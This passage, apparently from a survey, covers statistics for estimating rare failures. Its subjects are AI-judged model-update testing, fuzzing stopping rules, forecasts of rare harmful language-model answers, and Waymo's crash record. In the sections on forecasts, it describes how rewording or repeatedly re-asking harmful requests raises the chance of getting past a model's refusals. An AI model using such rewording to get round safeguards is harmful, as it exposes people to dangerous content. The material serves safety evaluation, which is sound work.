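- The change is at least +5 points, and the change is at most −5 points. Rejecting both of these claims shows that the change is negligible.

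Each gambler must turn $1 into $40 instead of $20. Whatever the true change is, a wrong decision requires rejecting one of two true claims. Each of these claims has at most a 1 in 40 chance of being rejected, so the chance of a wrong decision is at most 5%, no matter when labelling stops.

The judge predicts every question's score and helps decide which questions people should label. A standard approach, Neyman allocation, concentrates on questions where the judge is unsure. But even if the judge is 99% confident that only the new version is right, a human label could show that only the old one is. As in Hsu and Shekhar's method, the gamblers must bet cautiously when a rarely chosen question could produce such a large surprise. Zhou and colleagues therefore give every question a minimum chance of selection, proportional to how far its score could fall below the judge's prediction.

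They replayed four updates on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, with Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge. Labelling at random without a judge took 5.4 times as many labels as their method on average, and Neyman allocation took 9.5 times as many. On EVOUNA, a set of human-graded answers to factual questions, the ratios were 2.4 and 2.75. None of the methods made a wrong decision in 28,800 replays.

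The large savings on MMLU-Pro depended on a judge far stronger than the tested models, which included Llama-2 and Mistral-7B. When only one version got a question right, the judge favoured that version about 98% of the time. Dorner and colleagues' limit doesn't apply to such a judge, but a company testing its best model may not have a judge that strong.

Updates close to the tolerance still needed many labels. In simulations where the true change was exactly five points, most runs needed labels for every question on which the two versions could differ. When the change was seven points and there were 3,000 questions that people might have to label, the method needed 1,535 labels with a judge that was 84% accurate and 518 with one that was 99.9% accurate.

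The 5% limit applies to each update separately, so the risk of at least one wrong decision grows with the number of updates. Zhou and colleagues suggest feeding the gamblers' final sums into procedures that limit the share of false findings across many updates. They also warn that the judge can exaggerate how much an update helped if it has the same biases as the feedback that guided the update's development. Human labels correct the estimate for this, so a developer who updates a model repeatedly needs to keep collecting them.

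## Experiments: estimating failures that testing has not yet shown

A developer may test a language model on a thousand queries and then release it to users who send billions a day. If none of the thousand leads to a harmful answer, the zero-failure rule gives an upper bound of about 0.3% on the rate of harmful answers, with 95% confidence. At a billion queries a day, that bound allows up to three million harmful answers daily.

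A developer who can't run a much larger test can still use a small one to estimate failures that it didn't reveal. Researchers have based these estimates on how often the tests still turn up something new and on how close the tested queries came to producing a failure.

### Counting what appeared only once

The Good–Turing estimate gives the chance that the next random test will show a new kind of failure. If n is the number of tests so far and f₁ is the number of kinds that appeared exactly once, the chance is approximately

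f₁/n

*When To Stop Fuzzing*, a chapter of the online textbook *The Fuzzing Book*, introduces the estimate through Alan Turing's work on the Enigma cipher machine.

Suppose a tester runs 2,000 random digits through a model and sorts the 52 mistakes by cause. Crossed sevens account for 31, off-centre digits for 12 and open-topped fours for six. A stray pen stroke, a smudge and ink showing through the paper caused one each. Three causes appeared only once, so the chance that the next digit shows a mistake with a new cause is about 3/2,000, or 0.15%.

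This is because the tests are independent, so each of the 2,000 was equally likely to come last. The last test would have revealed a new kind of failure only if no other test had shown the same kind, which is true of three tests. It therefore had about a 0.15% chance of revealing something new, and the next test has almost the same chance. If kind i occurs with probability pᵢ, the estimate averages the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(n−1) over all kinds, while the true chance averages the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^n. The estimate is therefore slightly too high on average, but the difference is negligible for rare kinds.

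The estimate depends on how the tester sorts failures into kinds. If smudges and ink showing through count as one kind, that kind has appeared twice, and the estimate falls to 0.05%. The estimate also covers all the unseen kinds together, so it doesn't show how many there are or how much harm they would do.

### A stopping rule for automated software tests

Security researchers look for faults with fuzzers, programs that generate huge numbers of inputs and watch for crashes. A fuzzer can run for weeks without finding a crash, which leaves no failures to count. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) therefore counts the paths that inputs take through the program being tested, much as an ecologist counts species in a forest. A new crash would show up as a new combination of path and outcome, so the chance of seeing any new combination is an upper limit on the chance of a new crash.

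Böhme ran a popular fuzzer, AFL, on a widely used image library:

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tested | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen once | 447 | 95 |
| Estimated chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Expected wait for a new path | 1.5 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Time since the last new path | 18 minutes | 31 seconds |

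New paths had become about ten times rarer, but a tester relying on the time since the last new path, which AFL displayed, would have thought the tests were becoming more productive. A tester using the Good–Turing estimate can set an acceptable risk in advance, such as one in 100 million, and stop testing when the estimate falls below it.

A related formula gives a rough estimate of how many paths remain undiscovered. If f₂ paths have appeared exactly twice, about f₁²/(2f₂) are still missing. After 12 hours, 70 paths had appeared exactly twice, so the estimate was about 1,400 missing paths and about 6,400 in total. After a day, the estimated total was about 5,200, but the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths by the end of the week.

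If the inputs had been independent, the zero-failure rule would have given a much lower limit on the crash rate after a day, about one in 40 million. The Good–Turing limit is higher because it counts every new path, and most new paths don't crash. It is more useful for checking whether the tests are still reaching new behaviour, or for estimating how often new kinds of failure will turn up after some have been found.

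The estimate works less well when the tester counts pieces of code instead of whole paths, because one input can reach hundreds of new pieces. In an example from Lee and Böhme (2025), *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, the hundredth input enters an unexplored part of a program. The number of pieces reached by only one input jumps from 4 to 1,021, and the estimated probability becomes 10.21, which is impossible. Their correction counts the inputs that reached at least one piece no other input reached. Three of the 100 inputs did, so the estimate is 3%.

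They tested both versions on eight programs for 24 hours, 20 times each. To find the true chance of reaching new code at any point, they ran as many inputs again as they had run so far and counted those that reached new code. For seven of the eight programs, the average error of the Good–Turing estimate was larger than the true value. In one run on the font library FreeType, 425 pieces of code appeared only once, but they came from 59 inputs. When the fuzzer ran as many inputs again as it had run so far, 58 of the new inputs reached new code.

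A poor estimate can waste a lot of testing time. With a threshold of one in 1,000, testing of the database program SQLite should have stopped after about six minutes. The Good–Turing rule stopped it after nearly six hours, and the corrected rule after seven minutes. The median error in the stopping time was 127% for Good–Turing and 17% for the corrected rule, excluding one program on which both did very badly. On four programs with real bugs, however, even the corrected estimate was on average about 40 to 350 times the true chance of finding a new bug, so a tester who relied on it would usually test for much too long.

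Estimates can err in the opposite direction when a fuzzer adapts to its results. Many fuzzers keep any input that reaches new code and try variations of it, so the chance of finding a particular fault rises as testing goes on. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that estimators designed for random tests substantially underestimate the risk in this case. An engineer who stopped testing because of such an estimate might have needed to continue for orders of magnitude longer. Estimators designed for adaptive fuzzers are still inaccurate. In Lee and Böhme's experiments, one typically gave estimates that were too low by a factor of about 2,600, and their own typically gave estimates that were too high by a factor of about 33.

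Ecologists normally extrapolate only to about twice the size of the sample, and even that can go wrong. After ten minutes of testing, the fuzzer AFL had run 70.5% of the image library's statements. Böhme extrapolated that it would have run 71.7% after 15 minutes, but it had run 83.3%, because it had suddenly reached a new part of the program. A developer who tests a language model on a thousand queries has to extrapolate to much more than twice the sample.

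### Extending the line from the worst queries

A language model can answer the same query differently each time, so a query that produced a refusal may have had a small chance of producing a harmful answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) measures that chance, p, for every test query. The highest values show how close the model came to failing, even if it never failed during the test. Jones, Tong and colleagues then forecast the highest value among many more queries.

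They first convert each probability to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p and spreads out very small probabilities. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. For the highest scores, the method assumes a straight line:

ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest test scores. The worst of n queries should score about as high as the level that one query in n exceeds, so they set S to 1/n and solve for the score:

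Q(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

Converting this back gives the forecast probability, e^(−e^(−Q(n))).

Suppose one test query in 100 has at least a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a one-in-10,000 chance. The line through these two points has a ≈ −5.68 and b ≈ −19.5. In terms of the original probabilities, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the exponent by two thirds:

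| Number of queries | Forecast for the worst query | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 10⁻²·⁶⁷ | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹·⁷⁸ | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹·¹⁹ | 6.5% |

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the highest values in large samples. For many distributions, these values follow one of three curves. One is the Gumbel curve, for which S(ψ) = 1 − e^(−ε), where ε = e^(−(ψ−μ)/β) and μ and β are constants. At high scores ε is tiny, so S is almost equal to ε, and ln S is almost exactly −ψ/β + μ/β, which is a straight line. Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel curve by analogy with the way language models improve with more training, so only experiments can show whether it fits. *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory* (2025) applies the same theory to ordinary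 software, to estimate the risk that a program's runs will show a larger discrepancy than any seen so far.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 kinds of dangerous technical information. They used between 100 and 1,000 of these queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 others, then compared the forecast with the actual worst result. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. For comparison, they also fitted a log-normal distribution to all the scores instead of only the top ten.

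The straight-line forecast was within a factor of ten of the true worst-query probability 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they may lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

The forecasts' average error on a logarithmic scale was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, the others must typically have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000. The average error fell from about 2.0 powers of ten with 100 test queries to 1.3 with 1,000. The log-normal fit had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten and hardly improved with more queries.

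Risk comes from the worst query and also from the combined effect of many queries that are each unlikely to cause harm. If 10,000 queries each have a one-in-10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, there is a 63% chance of at least one such answer. The researchers also forecast this combined risk by drawing query probabilities at random from the test results and the extended line. With 1,000 test queries, these forecasts were off by an average of 1.3 powers of ten, compared with 2.5 for the log-normal fit.

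Most of these experiments measured the probability of one exact wording of a harmful answer, so the same information in different words didn't count. A developer can calculate this probability without generating any text. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers generated at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and checked them for a key term. In 75% of cases, the forecasts were right about whether the worst query would produce the term in more than half of its answers. This took at least a million answers, and 100 answers per query are too few to measure a probability of one in 10,000.

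### Measuring rare answers with fewer samples

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reduces the amount of testing this requires. It first shows how much a single answer per query can miss. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it gave its single most likely answer to each. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, 74% of the requests led to at least one harmful answer.

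Their method, importance sampling, samples answers from an altered copy of the model that produces harmful answers more often. For each harmful answer, the tester divides its probability under the original model by its probability under the copy. The sum of these ratios, divided by the total number of answers sampled, estimates how often the original would give a harmful answer.

For example, suppose the original gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the copy gives one in ten. If every harmful answer is 1,000 times as likely from the copy, each one from the copy counts as a thousandth of a failure. Among 500 answers from the copy, about 50 will be harmful. Together they count as 0.05 failures, so the estimated failure rate for the original is 0.05/500, or one in 10,000. With 500 answers from the original, the tester would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answer.

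The copy has to remain similar to the original. If the alteration is too strong, the copy gives answers that the original would almost never give, and a few of these can dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues therefore tried alterations of different strengths on a tenth of the requests and chose the one they expected to give the least variable estimates.

On five models, the method's estimates generally matched those from plain repetition while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts in response to harmless questions, and it reduced the number of answers most when the behaviour was rare. The evidence is weaker for the smallest probabilities because the comparison used only 10,000 answers per request, too few to confirm a chance of one in a million, and the researchers excluded requests for which repetition had found no harmful answers.

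The method requires access to the model's parameters, which outside testers often lack. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the model's answers, and applies it to behaviours that waste computing power, such as extremely long answers. The tester runs a batch of prompts, keeps those with the longest answers, and varies them to create a new batch whose answers are at least as long. Repeating this produces longer and longer answers. If three rounds each keep the top tenth, and 20% of the final batch exceeds the target length, the estimated probability of an answer exceeding that length is 0.1³ × 0.2, or one in 5,000.

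Eshra and colleagues used this method on 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and obtained estimates with as few as 200 prompts. But a formula generated the prompts from another model's vocabulary, and the estimates varied substantially depending on which model that was. The researchers present the estimated probabilities as a way to compare models under the same conditions, and warn against reading them as predictions of how often the behaviour will occur in use.

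### When the forecasts go wrong

Forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues assume that the queries a deployed model receives will come from the same distribution as the test queries. Their experiments guaranteed this by drawing both from the same pool. A company can approximate this by testing on a random sample of recent queries, but users may find new uses for the model after the test.

Even a random sample from the right distribution can miss a rare and dangerous kind of query. If one query in 10,000 is of this kind, a test of 1,000 will probably include none, while a service that answers a billion queries will receive about 100,000. When the test misses them, the fitted line describes only the other queries, and the forecast may be far too low.

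Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested models on real prompts that a dataset had marked as toxic. From these tests, they forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word in a larger set of prompts. The forecast was too low for all 11 models they tried. In one case, which they chose to illustrate a large error, it was about 60 times too low, although the larger set had only about eight times as many prompts as the test.

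The forecast also assumes that the tail keeps its shape beyond the highest test scores. It is too low if scores among rarer queries rise faster than the line, and too high if they rise more slowly. In either case, the ten highest test scores may lie close to a straight line. Chance also affects the forecast, because another random test set would have a different top ten. Schwarzer and Niekum show that the usual way of fitting the line makes it too steep on average, which raises the forecasts. This may be why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too high more often than too low.

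People who want a harmful answer can also adapt to the model. Someone who gets a refusal can ask again, and if a query has a one-in-10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, 10,000 attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one. Rewording may work much faster. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword each harmful request in 25 ways, without trying to defeat the tested model's safeguards. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19%. A user who keeps the most promising wording and varies it again works like an adaptive fuzzer, so a forecast from fixed queries tends to underestimate the risk.

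Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to predict the worst result among queries they had set aside. If a share F of queries has a risk below some level, the chance that at least one of n queries exceeds it is 1 − Fⁿ. The predictions were accurate, but the test was fairly easy. They split 7,725 reworded requests at random, so nearly every original request would have had versions in both parts. The part they predicted was also only a little over twice as large as the part they measured.

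Nobody has checked such forecasts at the scale of a real service. Jones and colleagues used sets of at most 90,000 queries in their worst-query experiments and judged that simulating millions or billions would be prohibitively expensive. They suggest that developers keep measuring the highest probabilities after release and update the forecast as real queries arrive. This would catch gradual changes, but a sudden change in how people use the model could still cause harm before the forecast is updated.

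Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model to be easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a large collection of prompts into a small test set and a larger set that stands in for deployment, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error. They block adjustments that would raise a prompt's risk score, because a model could otherwise become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and lowered the worst-case risk. On the toxic prompts, a version of the method designed to change the model as little as possible typically reduced this error by a factor of 3.3 for one small model. The training will probably help less with dangerous kinds of prompt missing from the developer's collection.

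## Field records: how many miles show that a driverless car is safe

The only way to learn how often a system fails in use is to use it and count the failures. Public data on driverless cars are unusually good, because companies must report crashes to the US government and one of them, Waymo, also publishes its mileage. Anyone can therefore compare the number of miles statistically needed to show that a car is safe with the number actually driven.

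### Two warnings from 1993

Butler and Finelli judged that testing alone could not establish the reliability of life-critical software at failure rates such as one in a billion hours. By the zero-failure rule, showing that rate with 95% confidence takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running a thousand copies in parallel would still take about 340 years.

They also rejected a popular workaround, in which several teams write the program separately and the versions vote. If the versions failed independently, they would almost never fail together. But programmers tend to make similar mistakes, and showing that the versions are independent enough would take as much testing as before.

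Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics. Suppose an assessor starts with almost no opinion about the failure rate and then sees t hours without a failure. The chance of a further s hours without one is

t/(t + s)

After 10,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 10,000 is therefore 50%, and the chance of another billion is about one in 100,000. An assessor who is confident of a billion more after such a short test must have been nearly as confident before it, and needs other evidence to justify that earlier confidence.

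### The RAND calculation

Fatal car crashes are rare, but they happen more often than once in a billion hours. In 2013, 32,719 people died on US roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. At 25 miles per hour, that is one death in about 3.7 million hours. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that their death rate is no higher.

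The RAND report "Driving to Safety" treats each mile as a test that the car passes or fails. By the zero-failure rule, a driverless car would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour covers 21.9 million miles a year, so it would need about 12.5 years to cover the required distance. Google's 55 test cars had driven only 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode by 2015.

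Measuring the death rate takes much longer than ruling out a higher one. With x deaths, the 95% margin is about 1.96/√x of the measured rate. A 20% margin therefore requires 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The fleet of 100 cars would need about 400 years to drive that far.

Kalra and Paddock also set up a test of whether a fleet is safer than human drivers. A fleet whose true death rate is 20% lower than the human rate needs about 5 billion miles for a 50% chance of passing. Larger improvements are easier to detect, which helps explain why Waymo has shown so much with fewer miles.

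### Waymo's record

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in and around Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. It compares the number of crashes they had with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It counts every crash in traffic in which a Waymo car and another road user or object touched, whoever was at fault, and classifies each crash by the worst injury to anyone involved.

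| Outcome | Crashes expected from human drivers | Waymo's crashes | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The counts follow from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals treat the human rates as exact, which has little effect because people have driven billions of miles in these areas.

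The improvement varies by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had 404. It had 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with an expected 169. Rear-end crashes now make up nearly half of its injury crashes.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, made an independent comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). It covers crashes from 2021 to 2024, when Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a driver. Companies had to report even tiny scrapes, which human drivers seldom report. The researchers therefore read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police.

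Waymo had 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. Its rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. For crashes with nonfatal injuries, the rate was 81% lower, with an interval of 68% to 89%.

Austin was an exception, with 3.6 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 3.48 for human drivers. But Waymo's figure came from only two crashes in just over half a million miles, which is compatible with any rate from about 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 21 million miles there and reported 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had.

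### Counting the deaths

Waymo's mileage is now close to the 275 million miles in the RAND calculation, but that figure applies only if no deaths occur over that distance. At least two fatal crashes had involved Waymo's driverless cars by the end of June 2026. Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 incident tracker* describes a January 2025 crash in San Francisco as the first fatal crash to involve a truly driverless car.

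The other was in Tempe, Arizona, that September. Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona* (2025) reported that a motorcyclist ran into the back of an empty Waymo, and that another car then struck the rider and drove away. According to Waymo's account, reprinted in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, its car was slowing to turn and giving way to a pedestrian. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reported a further death, in Dallas in August 2026, which came after the cut-off for the mileage figure.

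With two deaths in 271.3 million miles, the 95% upper limit on the death rate is about 2.3 per 100 million miles, more than twice the RAND benchmark. A plan that allowed two deaths would have needed about 580 million miles.

The RAND benchmark is also a poor match for Waymo's record. It counts deaths on all US roads, including freeways, whereas Waymo's record counts cars involved in fatal crashes, mostly on city streets. Figures from Teoh and colleagues allow a closer comparison. Human drivers in Waymo's areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles off the freeways, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have been in about six fatal crashes by June 2026. Cars exactly as dangerous as human drivers would still have a 6% chance of being in two or fewer. The result suggests fewer deaths but is not quite significant at the usual 5% level. With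 a third fatal crash, the equivalent chance, of three or fewer, would be 15%. Waymo says that it has too few miles for a significant result on deaths.

A tester who excludes crashes in which the Waymo did nothing wrong has to exclude such crashes for human drivers too, because the human benchmark also includes drivers who were not at fault. In the fatal Tempe crash, the Waymo seems to have done nothing wrong. Teoh and colleagues judged that a Waymo had been the main contributor, or might have been, in only 10 of the 64 crashes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* looked at 78 later crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers.

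When a total is as low as three, each classification matters. Waymo's figures imply one crash with a serious or fatal injury in the Phoenix area, which includes Tempe and Scottsdale. Yet The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces a report of a June 2026 crash in Scottsdale, in which a speeding SUV hit a stopped Waymo and the SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if the police report does, and sets the crash aside if it can't get the report in time. One more crash would lower the reduction from 95% to 93%, so the main conclusion does not depend on this case.

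### Rarer events need more miles

The required distance depends on how rare the event is. The table repeats the two RAND calculations for each benchmark.

| Event | Human rate per million miles | Miles without the event to show a lower rate | Miles to measure the human rate to within 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million | 25 million |
| Crash with an airbag deployment | 1.61 | 1.9 million | 60 million |
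| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million | 460 million |
| Involvement in a fatal crash, Waymo's areas | 0.022 | 136 million | 4.4 billion |
| Death, whole United States | 0.0109 | 275 million | 8.8 billion |

As with any finished model, these distances don't depend on the size of the driving network or the number of sensors.

### New software and new cities

The zero-failure rule applies to a system that no longer changes, but Waymo's cars have changed as they accumulated miles. Crash reports collected by Platform Aeronaut list Version 10 of the driving software in March 2026 and Version 11 in July. Strictly speaking, the mile count restarts at zero with each new version, because a change that fixes one fault can introduce another.

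Waymo combines the miles driven by all versions, and says that dividing them would leave too few for a reliable comparison. The combined figure describes the service's history well, but it can hide a bad release. If the latest version had driven only the last 10 million miles and had serious crashes at twice the human rate, it would have added about four crashes to the total. The combined rate would still be 88% below the human benchmark.

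How long a new version takes to build up its own record depends on the type of event. Waymo drove between 3.5 and 4 million miles a week in the first half of 2026. At that pace, 14 million miles take about four weeks, but the 136 million needed for fatal crashes take eight or nine months, and the company may have changed the software again by then.

Some faults also cause few crashes until circumstances are unlucky, so a fleet can have a low average crash rate despite them. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 after its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) links to a report of another recall, of almost 3,900 cars, for driving into freeway construction zones.

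A new city changes the input distribution. Even among Waymo's current areas, human drivers' rate of serious crashes ranges from 0.10 per million miles in Phoenix to 0.39 in San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to future locations or to other companies. None of the five areas gets much snow, so the record contains almost no evidence about driving in snow.

Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes in Atlanta because it had none there in 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have had about two over the same distance, and a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have a 15% chance of having none. In Los Angeles, where human drivers would have had about ten, having none is strong evidence that Waymo's cars are safer.

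### Which human drivers to compare with

Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo gives more weight to the dense parts of the city where its cars drive most, and assumes that people fail to report 32% of injury crashes. Teoh and colleagues use police reports from the whole urban area. When counting Waymo's crashes, they also leave out some minor injuries that Waymo includes. Waymo's method shows 90% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark, and theirs shows about 76% fewer.

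Another objection, from TechSpot, is that the average driver includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. Kalra and Paddock report that alcohol is a factor in 41% of fatal crashes. If sober drivers had a death rate 41% lower than the average, showing that a car does better than they do would take about 470 million miles without a death instead of 275 million. Waymo says it can't calculate crash rates for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. For serious injuries, the choice of benchmark hardly affects the conclusion, because Waymo's three crashes would be 90% below the benchmark even if it were half as high.

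Human drivers also tend to have older cars. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

Empty cars may account for part of the reduction in injuries. Of the 64 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, 31 involved a Waymo car with nobody inside, whereas a human-driven car always has at least one person inside who could be hurt. Waymo replies that it also counts injuries outside its cars, and that airbag deployments, which don't depend on whether anyone is inside, have fallen by about as much.

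### Evidence that arrives after release

Waymo opened its public service in Phoenix in 2020, and its cars drove about 74,000 miles there without a driver that year. The zero-failure rule requires 800,000 miles even for crashes with any injury. Waymo had also tested with human supervisors on board, but a supervisor who takes over prevents some of the failures that the test is meant to count.

The strongest evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers therefore came from carrying passengers on public roads. Waymo says it uses simulations, track tests and a written safety argument to decide whether a version is safe enough to release, then checks that decision against the crash record. It also cites a later RAND study, which found that releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting for much better ones. The argument for early release assumes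 that the first cars are at least slightly safer, which a developer can't show beforehand by counting miles.

### Making rare events frequent

In a simulation, testers can make dangerous situations happen more often than they do on the road and then correct the results for it. Feng, Sun and colleagues did this in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023) by training the vehicles around the tested car. Most of the time, these vehicles behave like those in recordings of real traffic. At selected moments, one of them is more likely than a human driver to do something dangerous, such as cutting in.

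The correction is importance sampling, which Angell and colleagues used for rare harmful answers. A crash counts less towards the estimated rate the more likely the altered traffic makes it.

A network has to learn which moments to alter, which is difficult because most traffic is uneventful. Feng and colleagues therefore removed the uneventful moments from its training data. In one experiment, this discarded 99.3% of the time steps and let the network learn to cause crashes, which it had failed to do when trained on all the data.

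On a simulated two-lane highway, the tested car crashed in about one in 6 million ordinary drives of 400 metres. Measuring that rate to within 30%, with 90% confidence, takes about 30 crashes, or 190 million drives. With the altered traffic, it took 91,000 drives on average. Crashes were about 20,000 times as frequent there, but the number of drives fell only about 2,100-fold, because some crashes counted for much more than others in the estimate, which made it less stable.

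Feng and colleagues also put a real car on two test tracks and surrounded it with virtual traffic. They reached the same precision after 156 drives on one track and 117 on the other. With ordinary traffic, each track would have required more than 20 million drives.

The estimate covers only dangers that the simulation can produce. Feng and colleagues varied the other vehicles and the shape of the road, but not the weather. If a car crashes when low sun blinds its camera, and the simulation leaves out low sun, the estimated rate of such crashes will be zero however many drives the tester runs.

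A University of Michigan team that includes Feng has since turned the method into a proposed assessment for outside testers. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines the method with a test of basic skills, similar to a driving licence test. Part II applies both to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. The system passed the tests for 6 of 14 skills, and hit the pedestrian in 79% of the cases where someone crossed away from a crosswalk.

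To estimate the crash rate, the team ran about 3,500 simulated laps of a test town, which took 936 hours of computing. The estimate was 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the rate for human drivers. During the laps, the team also found a fault that left the car stuck in a small roundabout when another vehicle edged into its path. The software's developers fixed the fault after the team reported it.

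The crash rate was so high that about 10,000 miles of ordinary simulated traffic would have been enough to estimate it to within 30%. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well the method would work on a car as safe as Waymo's. The team also gave the software the true positions of all other road users, so the test couldn't reveal a failure to detect a pedestrian. They name the gap between simulation and real roads as one of the biggest remaining problems. Their simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, close to the real rate of 3.00, but people may behave differently around a driverless car.

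The team also tried the skills test on a real Tesla, which passed all ten cases, five for each of two skills. If those cases had been a random sample, ten passes would rule out only failure rates above 26%.

### Counting evidence from before the test

The RAND calculation leaves out what engineers know before a car drives its first mile. Waymo, for example, reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. Bayesian methods can include such evidence, but the result depends on how the assessor turns it into a probability.

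In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor supplies only a small part of that judgement, and the calculation assumes the worst about the rest. Zhao, Strigini and colleagues applied it to road testing in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019). Suppose the assessor is confident, with probability θ, that the death rate is no higher than some low value e, and wants to become confident, with probability c, that it is no higher than the human rate p.

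After n miles without a death, the least favourable possibility puts the probability θ exactly at e and the rest just above p, where a dangerous car is hardest to distinguish from a safe one. Updating these two probabilities gives

n = ln[c(1 − θ)/((1 − c)θ)]/(p − e)

The table uses the RAND benchmark for p and a tenth of it for e, with c at 95%.

| Initial confidence that the death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate | Miles needed without a death |
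|---|---|
| 50% | 300 million |
| 70% | 214 million |
| 80% | 159 million |
| 90% | 76 million |

Strong initial confidence removes the need for most of the driving, but an assessor who starts at 50% needs more miles than the RAND calculation requires. Other evidence has to justify the initial confidence. If 90% confidence rests on a simulation without sun, the assessor still has to show that the car is safe in sunlight.

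Deaths during the test make the method sensitive to one more assumption. A car with a death rate of zero would never have had a fatal crash, so the assessor must say how low the rate could be. Suppose the car had two fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles, the human rate is 2.2 per 100 million, and the assessor was 90% confident before the test that the car's rate was at most a tenth of the human rate. If the car's rate can't be lower than a tenth of the human rate, the final confidence that the car is no more dangerous than human drivers is 95%. If it could be as low as a hundredth of the human rate, the final confidence is only 25% in the worst case, because two fatal crashes would be very surprising for such a safe car.

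The method is more useful for software updates, where the old version's record is relevant evidence. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that the old version has serious crashes at no more than a fifth of the human rate, and 90% confident that the new version is at least as safe. The chance that either belief is wrong is at most 15%, so the assessor can be at least 85% confident that the new version also meets that limit. By the same formula, the new version then needs about 7 million miles without a serious crash instead of 14 million. Waymo's fleet would drive those 7 million miles in about two weeks.

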